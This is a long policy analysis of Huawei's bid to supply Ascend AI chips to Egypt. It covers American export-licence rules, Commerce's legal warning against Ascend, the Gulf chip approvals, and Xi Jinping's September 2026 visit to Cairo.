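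Egypt has reason to care about credit. Its foreign debt exceeds $165 billion, its revenue from the Suez Canal has fallen to about $4.7 billion, and its IMF loan programme ends in December 2026. It has also doubled a currency-swap line with China, which reduces its need for dollars. But neither the price nor the currency of Huawei's offer is public, so there is too little evidence for the conclusion in theCUBE Research's article that finance will decide the matter and that a bid in dollars without cheap loans cannot compete. By the same article's figures, Egypt plans to invest between $500 million and $860 million a year from the 2026/27 financial year, so it should be able to afford $12 million or even $40 million for chips. Credit would matter more for any later expansions.

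Huawei has a schedule, while the Americans have not published one. Adeli expects Huawei to be faster and probably cheaper, and theCUBE Research advises Egypt to reject any consortium that cannot meet a 12-month schedule. An American bidder would first need an export licence. Nvidia could then ship a few hundred chips quickly, but preparing a building and its power supply would take longer, and about as long for either side. Power may be the bigger obstacle, since Egypt had rolling blackouts in 2023 and 2024. In Kenya, a $1 billion Microsoft project failed in May 2026 because there was not enough electricity, theCUBE Research reports. That project, apparently the data centre that the Biden administration had promoted, is the nearest African precedent for an American offer.

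The conditions attached to American chips could be the most serious objection. Tareq Amin, the head of the Saudi AI company Humain, promised not to buy Huawei equipment while seeking American approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Egypt would find a similar promise harder to keep, because Huawei runs a public cloud in Cairo and has supplied Egyptian networks for decades. A promise limited to the new data centre would be much easier to keep.

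theCUBE Research's article defends American conditions as at least visible and open to negotiation, unlike a Chinese supplier's duties to its own intelligence services. This is only partly true, because Commerce did not publish the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" it attached to its Gulf approvals. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged it to publish them.

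Neither supplier would make Egypt independent. American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and China's 2017 intelligence law obliges Chinese companies to assist the state. Washington could also revoke a licence, and tighter American restrictions could interrupt Huawei's deliveries of chips or software updates after the centre opened, as Azzam points out. Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant who also spoke to Alhurra, adds that hosting the servers does not give Egypt control of the software, the updates or the encryption keys.

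Most of the remedies are the same whoever wins. Egypt could insist on holding the encryption keys, employing its own operators with full access to the machines, and agreeing the cost of leaving before it signs. It could also keep its AI models, such as Karnak, the national Arabic language model it launched in February 2026, separate from the hardware. Whoever holds a model's weights can move it to other machines, though moving between Nvidia and Huawei's Ascend chips takes some engineering.

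Egypt might prefer to buy from both Huawei and American suppliers. Brazil is building one Chinese and one American AI supercomputer, and Olander says that companies generally like to spread their purchases among suppliers. Channel Insider observes that a second bidder would strengthen Egypt's negotiating position even if Egypt didn't split the order. Splitting it would depend mainly on whether Washington accepted Huawei's presence in another part of the same government's AI system. If Washington demanded a promise like Humain's, Egypt would have to choose between Huawei and the American suppliers.

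### Washington's reasons, stated and attributed

Officials have explained why they want to export American AI in general, but none has explained on the record why this tender mattered. When Commerce opened the programme to applicants, William Kimmitt, its under secretary for international trade, spoke of American jobs and AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration. Fogel said more bluntly in July, "This is a race America has to win." Together with the executive order's aim of reducing dependence on adversaries, these statements amount to an argument about market share and influence.

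Unnamed officials had made a more specific version of the argument a year before the Egyptian bid. According to The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia*, they wanted to move quickly to stop Huawei from winning long-term customers and building up to larger exports. They were talking about the Gulf and Asia, but their argument fits Egypt well, since a small order there could lead to larger ones. Others warned that selling more American chips abroad might itself help Beijing.

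Commentators have suggested other motives for Washington's approach. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI Rivalry Escalates in Egypt* (2026) says Washington fears Chinese access to sensitive Egyptian data, the spread of China's surveillance methods, and damage to American investments in the Gulf, but it attributes none of these fears to an official.

The worry about data is plausible, whether or not it influenced anyone in Washington. *Le Monde* reported in 2018 that data from the African Union's headquarters, which had Huawei equipment, had been sent to Shanghai every night for five years. All the parties denied it, and nobody has publicly confirmed how it would have worked. The *Wall Street Journal* found that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, but found no evidence that Beijing or Huawei's leadership was directly involved. The Uganda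 and Zambia cases are closer to what Huawei offered Egypt, and the danger there came from the governments that were Huawei's customers as much as from China.

There is less support for the idea that Washington wanted to stop the spread of surveillance. Bloomberg could not establish what uses an American offer would cover or whether Washington would restrict any of them. If stopping surveillance were the main reason, the administration would presumably want such limits, but the spokesperson spoke of respecting sovereignty, which suggests leaving the choice to Cairo. Nobody outside the talks can confirm theCUBE Research's claim that the American bid imposes no restrictions on use, because no bid has been published. It is also hard to see how 2,008 chips in Egypt would put American companies' investments in the Gulf at risk, since they are building there on a vastly larger scale.

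The on-record US statement about the bid contains no warning, although some headlines say the United States "warned" about it, including one from Modern Diplomacy that Adeli cites. The administration had earlier told the world that using certain Huawei accelerators without American approval could bring legal penalties, but Bloomberg could not establish whether officials had raised this with Cairo. The "warns" in another headline, from Compton (2026), *China narrows America's AI lead as Huawei expands its global tech footprint*, refers to Keith Krach, a former State Department official who was speaking about Huawei's expansion in general, three weeks before the Egyptian bid became public.

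Washington objected to Malaysia's plan for Huawei chips. The Malaysian government distanced itself from the plan a day after a deputy minister promised 3,000 units, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). US officials may have privately objected to Egypt's plan too, but Bloomberg's sources described an attempt to find something else for Cairo to buy.

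## Export licences for American chips and the legal warning over Ascend

American law affects both sides of the Egyptian tender. Nvidia and AMD need a licence from the US Commerce Department to ship AI chips to Egypt, so the administration can refuse or reshape any American offer, including one it requested. Commerce also maintains that Huawei probably produced its Ascend chips in breach of American export rules, and that anyone who uses them, in any country, risks a penalty. The licence requirement is routine, but the warning about Ascend rests on several presumptions and is much harder to enforce.

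### Why chips for Egypt need a licence

The licence requirement comes from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that took effect on 17 November 2023. The Bureau had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and Macau a year earlier. Chips could still reach China through other countries, so the 2023 rule extended the requirement to countries on three existing lists. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. A country on one of these lists is exempt if it also belongs to A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer US partners.

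Egypt is in D:4, so American chips for its data centres need a licence. The requirement comes from an older American judgement about missiles combined with a newer worry about China, not from anything Egypt has done with AI. D:4 countries also face a separate restriction on goods meant for rockets or drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres. Huawei's bid includes unspecified military uses, so an American supplier offering the same would have to make sure that none of them involved such weapons, or get permission for that too.

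The rule applies to chips above a threshold of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the bit length of each calculation. The main threshold is 4,800, but some slower chips also qualify if their performance is high enough for their area. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 and its B300 about 54,000, so any chip that an American company would seriously propose for a training cloud exceeds the main threshold. Related entries on the control list cover servers and other equipment containing these chips. The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that provision, Nvidia might have been able to ship its processors from Taiwan to Cairo without a US licence.

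The exporter applies for the licence, and the Bureau presumes approval for most buyers outside Macau and the D:5 countries. It presumes denial if the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau would therefore presume approval for chips sold to an Egyptian ministry, but denial for chips sold to Huawei's public cloud in the same city. The State Department can also review applications, so the officials who were looking for an American offer would have a say in licensing it.

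A presumption of approval still leaves room for conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed high-tech surveillance among its concerns when it explained its controls, so a ban on certain surveillance uses would fit the rules' stated purpose. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, on chips for China, provides precedents for other conditions. It caps an exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of its shipments to American customers. It also requires the final recipient to check its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. The cap would be pointless for a few hundred chips in Egypt, but the customer checks would make more sense because a training cloud can serve users in other countries as easily as local ones.

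### The diffusion rule and the law in late 2026

The Biden administration published the far broader AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in its last week. The rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Adeli writes that 18 trusted partners would have had unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips and that Egypt "was never going to sit in that top tier". Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

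Adeli calls this approach "exclusion by default". The description fits large data centres but not an order as small as Egypt's. The rule exempted orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs a year, and Huawei's whole offer equals roughly 1,000 H100s. An American company could probably have matched it without a licence.

The Commerce Department abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline. Allies and American AI companies had complained that it would hurt competitiveness and innovation, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Wiley. The department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it.

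For the next 18 months the worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations, but the Bureau enforced it only for the three older country groups and for companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. This left lawyers unsure how much of the 2023 regime still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau issued guidance confirming that Chinese-headquartered companies needed licences wherever they operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. Exports to Egypt clearly needed licences under both the 2023 rule and the version that the Bureau was enforcing when the State Department approached the American companies in 2026.

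The formal repeal came in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule, in force since 19 November, restores the earlier licence requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers unusually likely to let chips reach prohibited buyers. The 2023 presumption of approval is probably still the best guide to how officials would treat an Egyptian ministry, although they don't have to decide quickly or approve without conditions.

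The November rule also applies after delivery. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses controlled American chips to provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or about 220 B300s. A cloud with enough B300s to match Huawei's offer would reach about 16 million, so it would need a licence only if such companies could use three-quarters of it. However, linked data centres count together, so a small site could cross the threshold as part of a larger network. The requirement also applies to whoever runs the machines, even if they had no part in buying them. An Egyptian operator would therefore have to check where its customers are headquartered for as long as it kept the chips.

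The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. If the White House is that closely involved in chip controls, it may well take an interest in a politically visible licence for Cairo too.

### What the Gulf buyers received

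The US Department of Commerce has authorised G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, dates the approvals to 19 November 2025. Each approval is more than a hundred times the size of the order Egypt would need to match Huawei's offer. Lee cites the approvals as evidence that American companies do business in the region on a different scale from Chinese ones. The comparison is reasonable, although an approval sets a maximum and doesn't show how many chips the buyer has taken.

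The security conditions on both approvals are unpublished. The department said only that the Bureau was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance.

The Emirates received much better terms on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) confirms commentators' reports that Washington moved the country from country group D:4 to A:5. This change would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but the Bureau kept the requirement for every buyer in the Emirates except those on an approved list.

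The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies, among them Microsoft. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify unless the Bureau adds them. G42 and Core42 will lose their place on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau decides otherwise. Under the rule, they can keep it either by becoming American companies by that date or by applying again. Anyone else can apply too. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

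Washington said it made the change because of its close military ties with the Emirates, their own export controls and their investment in the United States, valued in the rule at over $1 trillion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Emirates had also reaffirmed a promise to match investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. Egypt has long-standing military ties with Washington but far less money to invest. It would also ask for far fewer chips, so it might not need to offer as much.

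The exemption for government agencies would interest Cairo most, since ministries would be the main users of the data centres in the tender. If Egypt got similar terms, a ministry could import Nvidia chips without a licence, but a state-owned company running the same centre for it would need one. The July rule also made it easier for the Emirati government to import some goods that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, a category that includes police equipment. This is further evidence that surveillance is not Washington's main concern in the region, at least when the buyer is a close partner.

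The table shows how differently the rules treat buyers of the same chip, an Nvidia B300, in December 2026.

| Buyer | Licence needed? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian ministry | Yes | Presumption of approval under the 2023 policy |
| Microsoft data centre in Egypt | Yes | Presumption of approval under the 2023 policy |
| Huawei's cloud in Egypt | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Approved in 2025 for up to 35,000 chips, with conditions |
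| Microsoft data centre in Malaysia | No | The exporter must report the shipment |
| Microsoft data centre in the Emirates | No | On the approved list |
| Emirati ministry | No | On the approved list |
| G42 in the Emirates | No | On the approved list until 6 April 2027 |

Microsoft can equip a data centre in the Emirates or Malaysia without waiting for a licence, but it would need one in Egypt. This is awkward for the State Department, which wanted American companies to move quickly there. The administration could fix this by adding Egypt to the exemption for American companies or by quickly approving a single application, but it has not announced either.

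### The legal argument against Ascend

The warning about Huawei's chips also dates from 13 May 2025, the day Commerce gave up the diffusion rule. The legal argument appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), and it has five steps:

1. The chip is powerful enough to fall under the same control as Nvidia's, and the company that developed or produced it is based in China or another D:5 country.
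2. The chip is subject to American export rules even though it is Chinese, because its designers probably used American software or technology, or its factory probably used machines that derive from American technology.
3. Several stages of its production therefore needed an American licence. These include sending the design files to the factory and sending the finished chip back to the designer. Any transaction involving certain companies on the Entity List, Huawei among them, also needed one.
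4. Unless the Bureau granted those licences, somebody probably broke the law while making the chip.
5. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance, transport or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it.

Under the guidance, offenders could face prison, fines and the loss of export privileges, which would cut them off from American goods. The only activity the Bureau promises not to penalise is technical analysis of an individual chip to find out what it can do.

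Most of these steps are hard to dispute. Outside specialists believe that China's leading chip factories still depend on American machines, and Commerce very probably never licensed Huawei to make its best AI chips. The argument is strongest for Ascend chips containing silicon from TSMC, because the Taiwanese company would have needed American permission to make it for Huawei. It would be weakest for a chip designed and made using only Chinese software and machines. Huawei may have such a chip one day, but the guidance is based on the presumption that it doesn't yet.

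The fifth step depends on what the user knows. An Egyptian official who bought an Ascend server in 2024 could have truthfully said that nobody had told him it might be illegal. The Bureau made that defence much harder by publishing the guidance. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, describes the guidance as notice to people and companies in the United States and abroad that the chips probably involve a violation. Giving notice may be the guidance's most important legal effect, since the prohibition was already in force.

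The Bureau advises anyone who plans to use such a chip to ask the supplier first whether the US has granted the necessary permissions. This advice is nearly useless to Egypt, because Huawei almost certainly has no licence to show, and asking would only create a record that the ministry had known about the problem.

### The change of wording

In its first press release on 13 May, the Commerce Department said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, a much stronger claim than the one in the guidance. The department soon replaced this with a sentence about alerting industry to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

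The revised wording fits the legal argument better, because the Bureau reasons from what "likely" happened during production, which is not enough to state that every user is breaking the law. A user could in principle rebut the presumption by proving that a licence existed or that the chip contained no American technology.

The revision may matter less in practice than it seems. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, Crowell & Moring told clients that the guidance "amounts to prohibitions" on using, selling, financing or servicing the chips, for both Americans and foreigners. The firm added that none of the usual licence exceptions apply, because General Prohibition Ten requires its own waiver. Lawyers tend to advise caution, and few of their clients would test the point in court, so a bank or software company with American business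 would probably avoid an Ascend project under either version of the press release.

### Whether the guidance covers the Ascend 950

The Bureau's guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It does not name the 950 series because Huawei did not present those chips until September 2025, four months after the guidance came out. At least 1,408 of the 2,008 chips in Huawei's offer are from the 950 series, but the Bureau's list is not complete, so leaving a chip off it does not by itself exempt that chip.

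But the Bureau calls the list "not exhaustive", and the prohibition applies to any Chinese chip that exceeds the performance threshold and involves a known violation. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* also reads the prohibition broadly. The 950DT has a total processing performance of 8,000, well above the threshold of 4,800. The 910B, Huawei's other option for the inference clusters, scores roughly 6,200 and is named on the list.

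It is still unclear whether making the 950 involved a violation. Huawei's suppliers have changed too little since the 910C to suggest that it did not, and the move from TSMC to SMIC does not rule one out, because SMIC also uses American equipment. If any 950DTs contain smuggled foreign memory, Commerce might have a second argument that there was a violation, and Egypt could not easily find out which memory its chips contained.

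The guidance therefore very probably covers every chip in Huawei's offer. Adding the 950 to the list would remove the little remaining doubt, and the Bureau said in 2025 that it would update the list as needed. An update would also be an easy way to put pressure on Cairo, because it would require no negotiation and would not mention Egypt.

### China's objection and the Malaysian case

China's commerce ministry objected within days. On 19 May 2025 it acknowledged that the Americans had changed their wording but said the measure was still discriminatory and distorted the market. It also accused Washington of undermining the trade truce the two countries had just agreed in Geneva. Two days later the ministry warned that any organisation or person who enforced or helped to enforce the measure might be violating China's law against foreign sanctions.

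A foreign buyer could therefore face legal threats from both the US and China. Egypt would risk American penalties if it used Ascend chips. If it turned Huawei down and gave the guidance as its reason, Beijing could in theory accuse it of enforcing an unlawful American measure. The Chinese threat is easier to avoid, because Egypt can reject a bid on price, quality or delivery time without mentioning American law. It has no obvious way to use Ascend chips without risking American penalties.

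Malaysia was the first government to get caught between the two. On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that the country would have 3,000 Ascend units running by 2026. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, treated the news as proof that Chinese companies were ready to export complete AI systems. The next day Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without explanation. Malaysian officials then described the project as a private one, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in the country.

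There is no public evidence that American officials threatened Malaysia with General Prohibition Ten, although the timing, six days after the guidance, could suggest that the legal warning had an effect. The officials also had other ways to apply pressure. Malaysia was building a large data-centre industry on Nvidia chips, and its government was negotiating over American tariffs. At the time, Malaysia could also import those chips without a licence and had good reason to protect that access. Most buyers there lost it anyway in November 2026, because of the risk that chips would be diverted to China.

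Egypt has less to lose than Malaysia because it has no comparable industry built on American chips and already needs licences for them. It also could not easily copy Malaysia's retreat, since the tender is its own and Huawei's bid could not be described as a private matter. It could cancel the tender or choose another supplier, but it could not present either as a clarification. However, Egypt had not announced that it would use Huawei's chips, so it had no promise to withdraw.

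### How Washington might enforce the warning

On paper, foreign governments have no special protection, because the American export regulations count them and their agencies as "persons", and the Bureau addressed its warning to all persons and companies in the United States and abroad. In practice, Commerce could hardly collect a fine from an Egyptian ministry, let alone imprison its officials, without causing a diplomatic crisis far more damaging than 2,008 chips could justify. Chinese companies also use hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips every day in open disregard of the guidance, so any enforcement abroad would have to be selective.

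The companies working with the ministry are easier targets. General Prohibition Ten covers finance, transport, storage and servicing, so it could apply to the bank that paid for the chips, the company that shipped them and the Egyptian contractor that maintained them. Many such companies depend on American software or equipment, and losing access to it would hurt them more than a fine. Commerce could also place the data centre's operator on the Entity List, as it has done with Huawei. The threat alone might raise the cost of the project, since a cautious bank would want a guarantee or a higher interest rate.

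US officials could also act without bringing a legal case. Because Egypt needs licences for American chips, they could delay or refuse applications from Egyptian buyers while the Egyptian government was using Ascend. The 2023 presumption of approval makes refusal harder to justify, but it would not prevent delay. The warning is difficult to enforce on its own, but the licence requirement gives Washington a way to press Egypt to heed it.

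The guidance also complicates any plan to buy from both American and Chinese suppliers. An American company that maintained Ascend servers, or managed them with its own software, would be servicing goods that the US government considers tainted. Egypt could still run a Chinese training cloud and an American one, but it would be safer to put them in separate buildings with separate staff and management systems. That would reduce the savings from sharing a site and make it harder to move work between the two clouds.

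### What officials may have told Cairo

Bloomberg could not establish whether American officials had raised the Ascend warning with Cairo, or whether an American offer would restrict particular uses. Al-Eqtisadiah mentions the separate licence requirement only as a way for the administration to impose conditions.

Some retellings confuse the licences with the warning. Channel Insider describes the licensing process as a source of leverage, then adds that Bloomberg could not tell whether officials had "raised that issue directly with Cairo". In Bloomberg's account, that uncertainty is about the Ascend warning. The difference matters because the licence requirement applies whether or not US officials raise it, and any Egyptian official who has tried to buy Nvidia chips since 2023 will know about it. Telling Cairo that it could face penalties for choosing Huawei would be a threat, and whether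 the Americans did so is among the most important unknowns about their response.

The guidance had been public for 15 months when the bid came to light, so Egyptian officials could have read it. Their lawyers may have raised it even if no American diplomat did. Egypt let Huawei bid, which suggests the guidance had not deterred it beforehand, but considering a bid commits a government to very little.

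## Cairo's first answer and Xi Jinping's visit

Egypt gave no public answer to Huawei's bid in the days after Bloomberg revealed it. The foreign ministry did not reply to Bloomberg's questions, and Business Today Egypt quoted no Egyptian official when it covered the story on 26 August. On 8 September Thompson wrote that Egypt had yet to announce a decision. By then Xi Jinping had visited Cairo, where he and President Sisi issued a joint statement promising more cooperation on data centres and semiconductors. The statement does not mention Huawei or the tender, though some commentators saw it as a boost for the company.

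The foreign ministry's silence is weak evidence of anything. Governments seldom discuss bids before choosing one, and the ministry was probably not running a tender for computers. Officials also had particular reasons to avoid the subject, because the bid covered military and surveillance uses and the Chinese president was due in six days. They faced little legal pressure to explain what they might do with a national population database. Egypt's data protection law exempts national security bodies, and the centre meant to enforce it was not yet operating, according to theCUBE Research. In the same article, theCUBE Research expected Egypt to choose a bid around November 2026.

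Egyptian newspapers did discuss the rivalry. On 3 September the daily Youm7 asked in a headline why the United States and China were competing for the Egyptian market, and presented the foreign interest as a sign that Egypt was gaining ground in the data-centre industry. This account flattered Egypt, so the government had little reason to dispute it.

### Xi's two days in Cairo

Both governments date Xi's visit to 1 and 2 September, although Alhurra had announced that it would last three days. Xi landed on Tuesday evening, according to the Associated Press report *China builds 'soft power' with Egypt as Jinping cultivates relationships* (Magdy, 2026). He had come from a summit in Kyrgyzstan of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a political and security group of ten countries. The next morning he held talks with Sisi, and the two watched officials sign a set of agreements. He flew out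 that day after lunch and a tour of the Grand Egyptian Museum, according to Xinhua's *Xi leaves Egypt after state visit* (2026).

The visit was Xi's first to Egypt in ten years. It officially marked the 70th anniversary of diplomatic relations with Egypt, which in 1956 became the first Arab or African country to establish them with China.

### The joint statement

The Egyptian Presidency's *Egypt-China Joint Communiqué on the Further Deepening of their Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026) has 21 points, three of which deal with AI or computing. In point 5, the presidents encourage companies from both countries to run joint projects in AI, digital transformation, renewable energy and local manufacturing. In point 6, the one that drew attention, the two sides agree to expand collaboration in "cloud computing, data centers, the data-driven economy, semiconductors, cybersecurity" and several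 other fields, including agriculture and car manufacturing. In point 14, Egypt commends China for launching the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, without promising to join it.

The wording differs slightly between languages. In the Arabic text, published in Vetogate's *21 بندًا، تفاصيل البيان المشترك المصري الصيني لتعزيز الشراكة الاستراتيجية* (2026), the presidents "support" joint AI projects, and the Chinese text published by Xinhua also uses this stronger verb. In the English text, they are "encouraging" companies. Neither verb commits Egypt to buying anything.

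The statement doesn't name any company, so the absence of Huawei's name proves little. The lack of anything resembling the tender is more telling. The statement doesn't mention AI accelerators, a training cloud or computing for ministries, and it sets no sum or deadline for data centres. "Semiconductors" could mean Ascend chips, but it could as easily mean a factory that packages simple chips for cars.

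Two less noticed passages could help Huawei. In point 7 the presidents welcome a larger currency swap and encourage banks in both countries to finance infrastructure and the "green and digital transitions". If Huawei wanted a Chinese state bank to lend Egypt the money for the data centres, the bank could cite this passage to defend the loan politically. Point 12 covers police and security cooperation, including joint work against organised crime and terrorism and faster talks on an extradition treaty. The city surveillance software that Huawei and iFlytek offered would fit under this point, although the statement doesn't refer to surveillance equipment.

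The statement also contains no direct reply to Washington. China had objected loudly in 2025 to the American warning about Ascend chips, and a joint text with a possible buyer would have been a good place to repeat the objection. But the statement does not mention export controls or name the United States, and comes closest with a general rejection of "unilateral actions". Xi went further in the talks, calling on both countries to oppose unilateralism and bullying, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt* (2026). The word "bullying" does not appear in the statement, which Sisi also approved, perhaps because Egypt preferred not to aim a joint document at Washington.

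### The signed agreements

AI was also the subject of at least one of the documents signed in front of the two presidents. Vetogate counts five such agreements and memoranda, including a list of priorities for cooperation. The Chinese ministry says they cover the Belt and Road (China's overseas infrastructure programme), AI, trade, and industrial supply chains. It also says the two sides signed more than 20 other documents during the visit, in fields such as the digital economy, science, education and transport.

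The ministry does not describe the terms of the AI document. It might concern training courses, research, shared standards or equipment, and it may refer to the tender. But if the two governments had settled a contract for the first confirmed export of Ascend chips, China would have had good reason to announce it. The next day, state television asked the ministry's spokesperson to say more about the visit. He repeated the list of subjects and added nothing about chips (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 3, 2026*, 2026). Bloomberg's questions in the published transcript were about Nepal and Venezuela.

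Financial News' *U.S.-China Showdown Over Egypt Data Center* (2026), a Korean report, suggested that the reference to data centres and semiconductors in these texts could strengthen Huawei's bid. That is possible, since an Egyptian official who favoured Huawei could now point to a presidential text. But the report does not compare the wording with earlier Egyptian-Chinese statements, so a reader cannot tell whether the reference was new or standard. Adeli goes further, writing that Xi's arrival gave "presidential weight" to the deal, but offers no evidence that the presidents discussed it.

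China's record elsewhere in the region is a reason for caution. Lee reports that a tracker run by Alhurra's parent organisation lists dozens of agreements since 2018 between Chinese technology companies and partners in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture in 2022. Many of the others have secret terms, so the tracker can't show how many led to spending. Still, friendly agreements on technology are much more common than large known contracts.

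### Egypt's ties with China and the United States

China is Egypt's largest trading partner. Magdy puts annual trade between the two at about $20 billion, compared with $15.7 billion between Egypt and the United States in 2025. Chinese investment in Egypt exceeds $10 billion and includes a business district east of Cairo and an electric railway. Egypt would like more balanced trade, and in the joint statement the presidents agreed to help more Egyptian products enter the Chinese market.

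Military contacts are also growing, from a low base. In August, days before Xi arrived, the Chinese and Egyptian air forces held a joint exercise at several Egyptian bases. It was only the second in their Eagles of Civilization series, according to *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi's Egypt Visit*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Hamzawy, 2026). China's J-16 fighters flew against Egypt's French-made Rafales for the first time. By the Chinese account, Sisi told Xi that Egypt was ready to strengthen military and security exchanges.

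None of this has replaced the United States. Hamzawy describes Washington as hugely important to Egypt in military cooperation and in diplomacy over Israel and the Palestinians, Libya and Sudan. The Media Line's *As US-Egypt Relations Strain, China Expands Influence in Cairo* is more pessimistic about the relationship, but also finds that Egypt is keeping its long military partnership with the Americans.

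In June, before Bloomberg reported the bid, the Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, concluded that Egypt puts Washington first while building defence, energy and technology ties with China, Russia and Europe. It calls this policy "strategic partnership without strategic alignment" and found that the wider ties had not produced a clear strategic shift. Egypt's own term is "strategic balance", a principle China praises in point 2 of the joint statement. Beijing thus publicly accepted that Egypt would keep working with China's rivals, which makes it harder to present the statement as Egypt choosing a side, in AI or anything else.

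### Whether Cairo was bargaining

Egypt may have been using each offer to improve the other. It had reason to want cheaper credit. The Belfer Center finds that the government rests its legitimacy on expensive megaprojects and increasingly depends on foreign money to build them. Serrari Group, a financial-advice firm, thinks the competition could get Cairo better terms on price, financing and technology transfer. The AI strategy's two-manufacturer rule is a milder, official version of the same idea.

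The published accounts don't show Egypt playing the bidders off against each other. They mention none of the signs that might suggest it, such as a lower price from Huawei, a new loan, or an Egyptian request that the Americans match a term of the Chinese offer. According to these accounts, Washington approached the American companies after it learned of Huawei's bid, not after an Egyptian request. Someone gave Bloomberg documents from the bid, and Bloomberg has not identified its sources. An Egyptian official hoping to attract a rival offer would have had a reason to do so, but so would an American official or a competitor of Huawei's.

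Egypt's delay fits bargaining and ordinary procurement equally well. A ministry comparing a 102-page Chinese presentation with an American offer that might never arrive would have taken more than ten days even if it were not bargaining. Egypt could also benefit from the rivalry without anyone in Cairo asking for more.

Hamzawy argues that Egypt is diversifying its partners, in technology as in military matters, so that it does not depend on one patron. This is close to the bargaining explanation but claims less, because a country can diversify by buying from both sides over many years without ever using one supplier's price to push down another's. There is good evidence of diversification, including the joint statement, but only circumstantial evidence that Egypt is bargaining over this tender.

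### Whether the visit had anything to do with the tender

The visit was easy to connect with the bid because Bloomberg's report and Xi's arrival were only six days apart. Al-Monitor's *Xi makes first Egypt visit in decade* (2026) made the connection in its headline, describing Cairo as "caught" in a row between the United States and China over AI.

But the anniversary and the Kyrgyzstan summit explain the visit's timing more simply. Egypt's foreign ministry was already celebrating the anniversary on 30 May, three months before the bid became public, according to The Peninsula's *Egypt looks to deepen strategic partnership with China at 70-year milestone* (2026). The summit meant Xi was already travelling at the start of September. Officials could hardly have organised a state visit, a 21-point statement and more than 20 agreements in under a week, so they had probably drafted most of the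 technology wording before Bloomberg published anything. That wording is therefore a poor guide to how Cairo reacted to the American approach.

The visit also concerned much larger matters than Huawei's bid. Hamzawy considers the wars in the Middle East its real motive. The Suez Canal has lost over 60 percent of its revenue, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has endangered China's energy supplies from the Gulf. Muhammad Zulfikar Rakhmat, a Middle East specialist in Jakarta, told Magdy that China had good reason to court Egypt, which controls the route that was still open. Neither Hamzawy nor Magdy mentions Huawei. Its chips, at an estimated $40 million, would equal 0.2 percent of a year's trade between China and Egypt.

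If Egypt made a bargain during the visit, it was more likely over water. China recognised Egypt's right to protect its supply of Nile water, and both governments called on the river's other users not to cause harm. Hamzawy considers this an important change, because Egypt had seen China as leaning towards Ethiopia in the dispute over the river. Egypt in turn repeated its support for China's position on Taiwan, which was not a new concession.

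Even if the visit was planned independently of the bid, it could have helped Huawei. Huawei's sales strategy reportedly follows Beijing's diplomacy, and China's relations with Egypt were visibly warm. Huawei may also have timed its bid for the visit. Thompson and Al-Monitor both date the bid to August, though they may only be giving the month of Bloomberg's report. Without the date of the tender or of Huawei's reply, nobody outside the process can tell whether the bid was timed for the visit.

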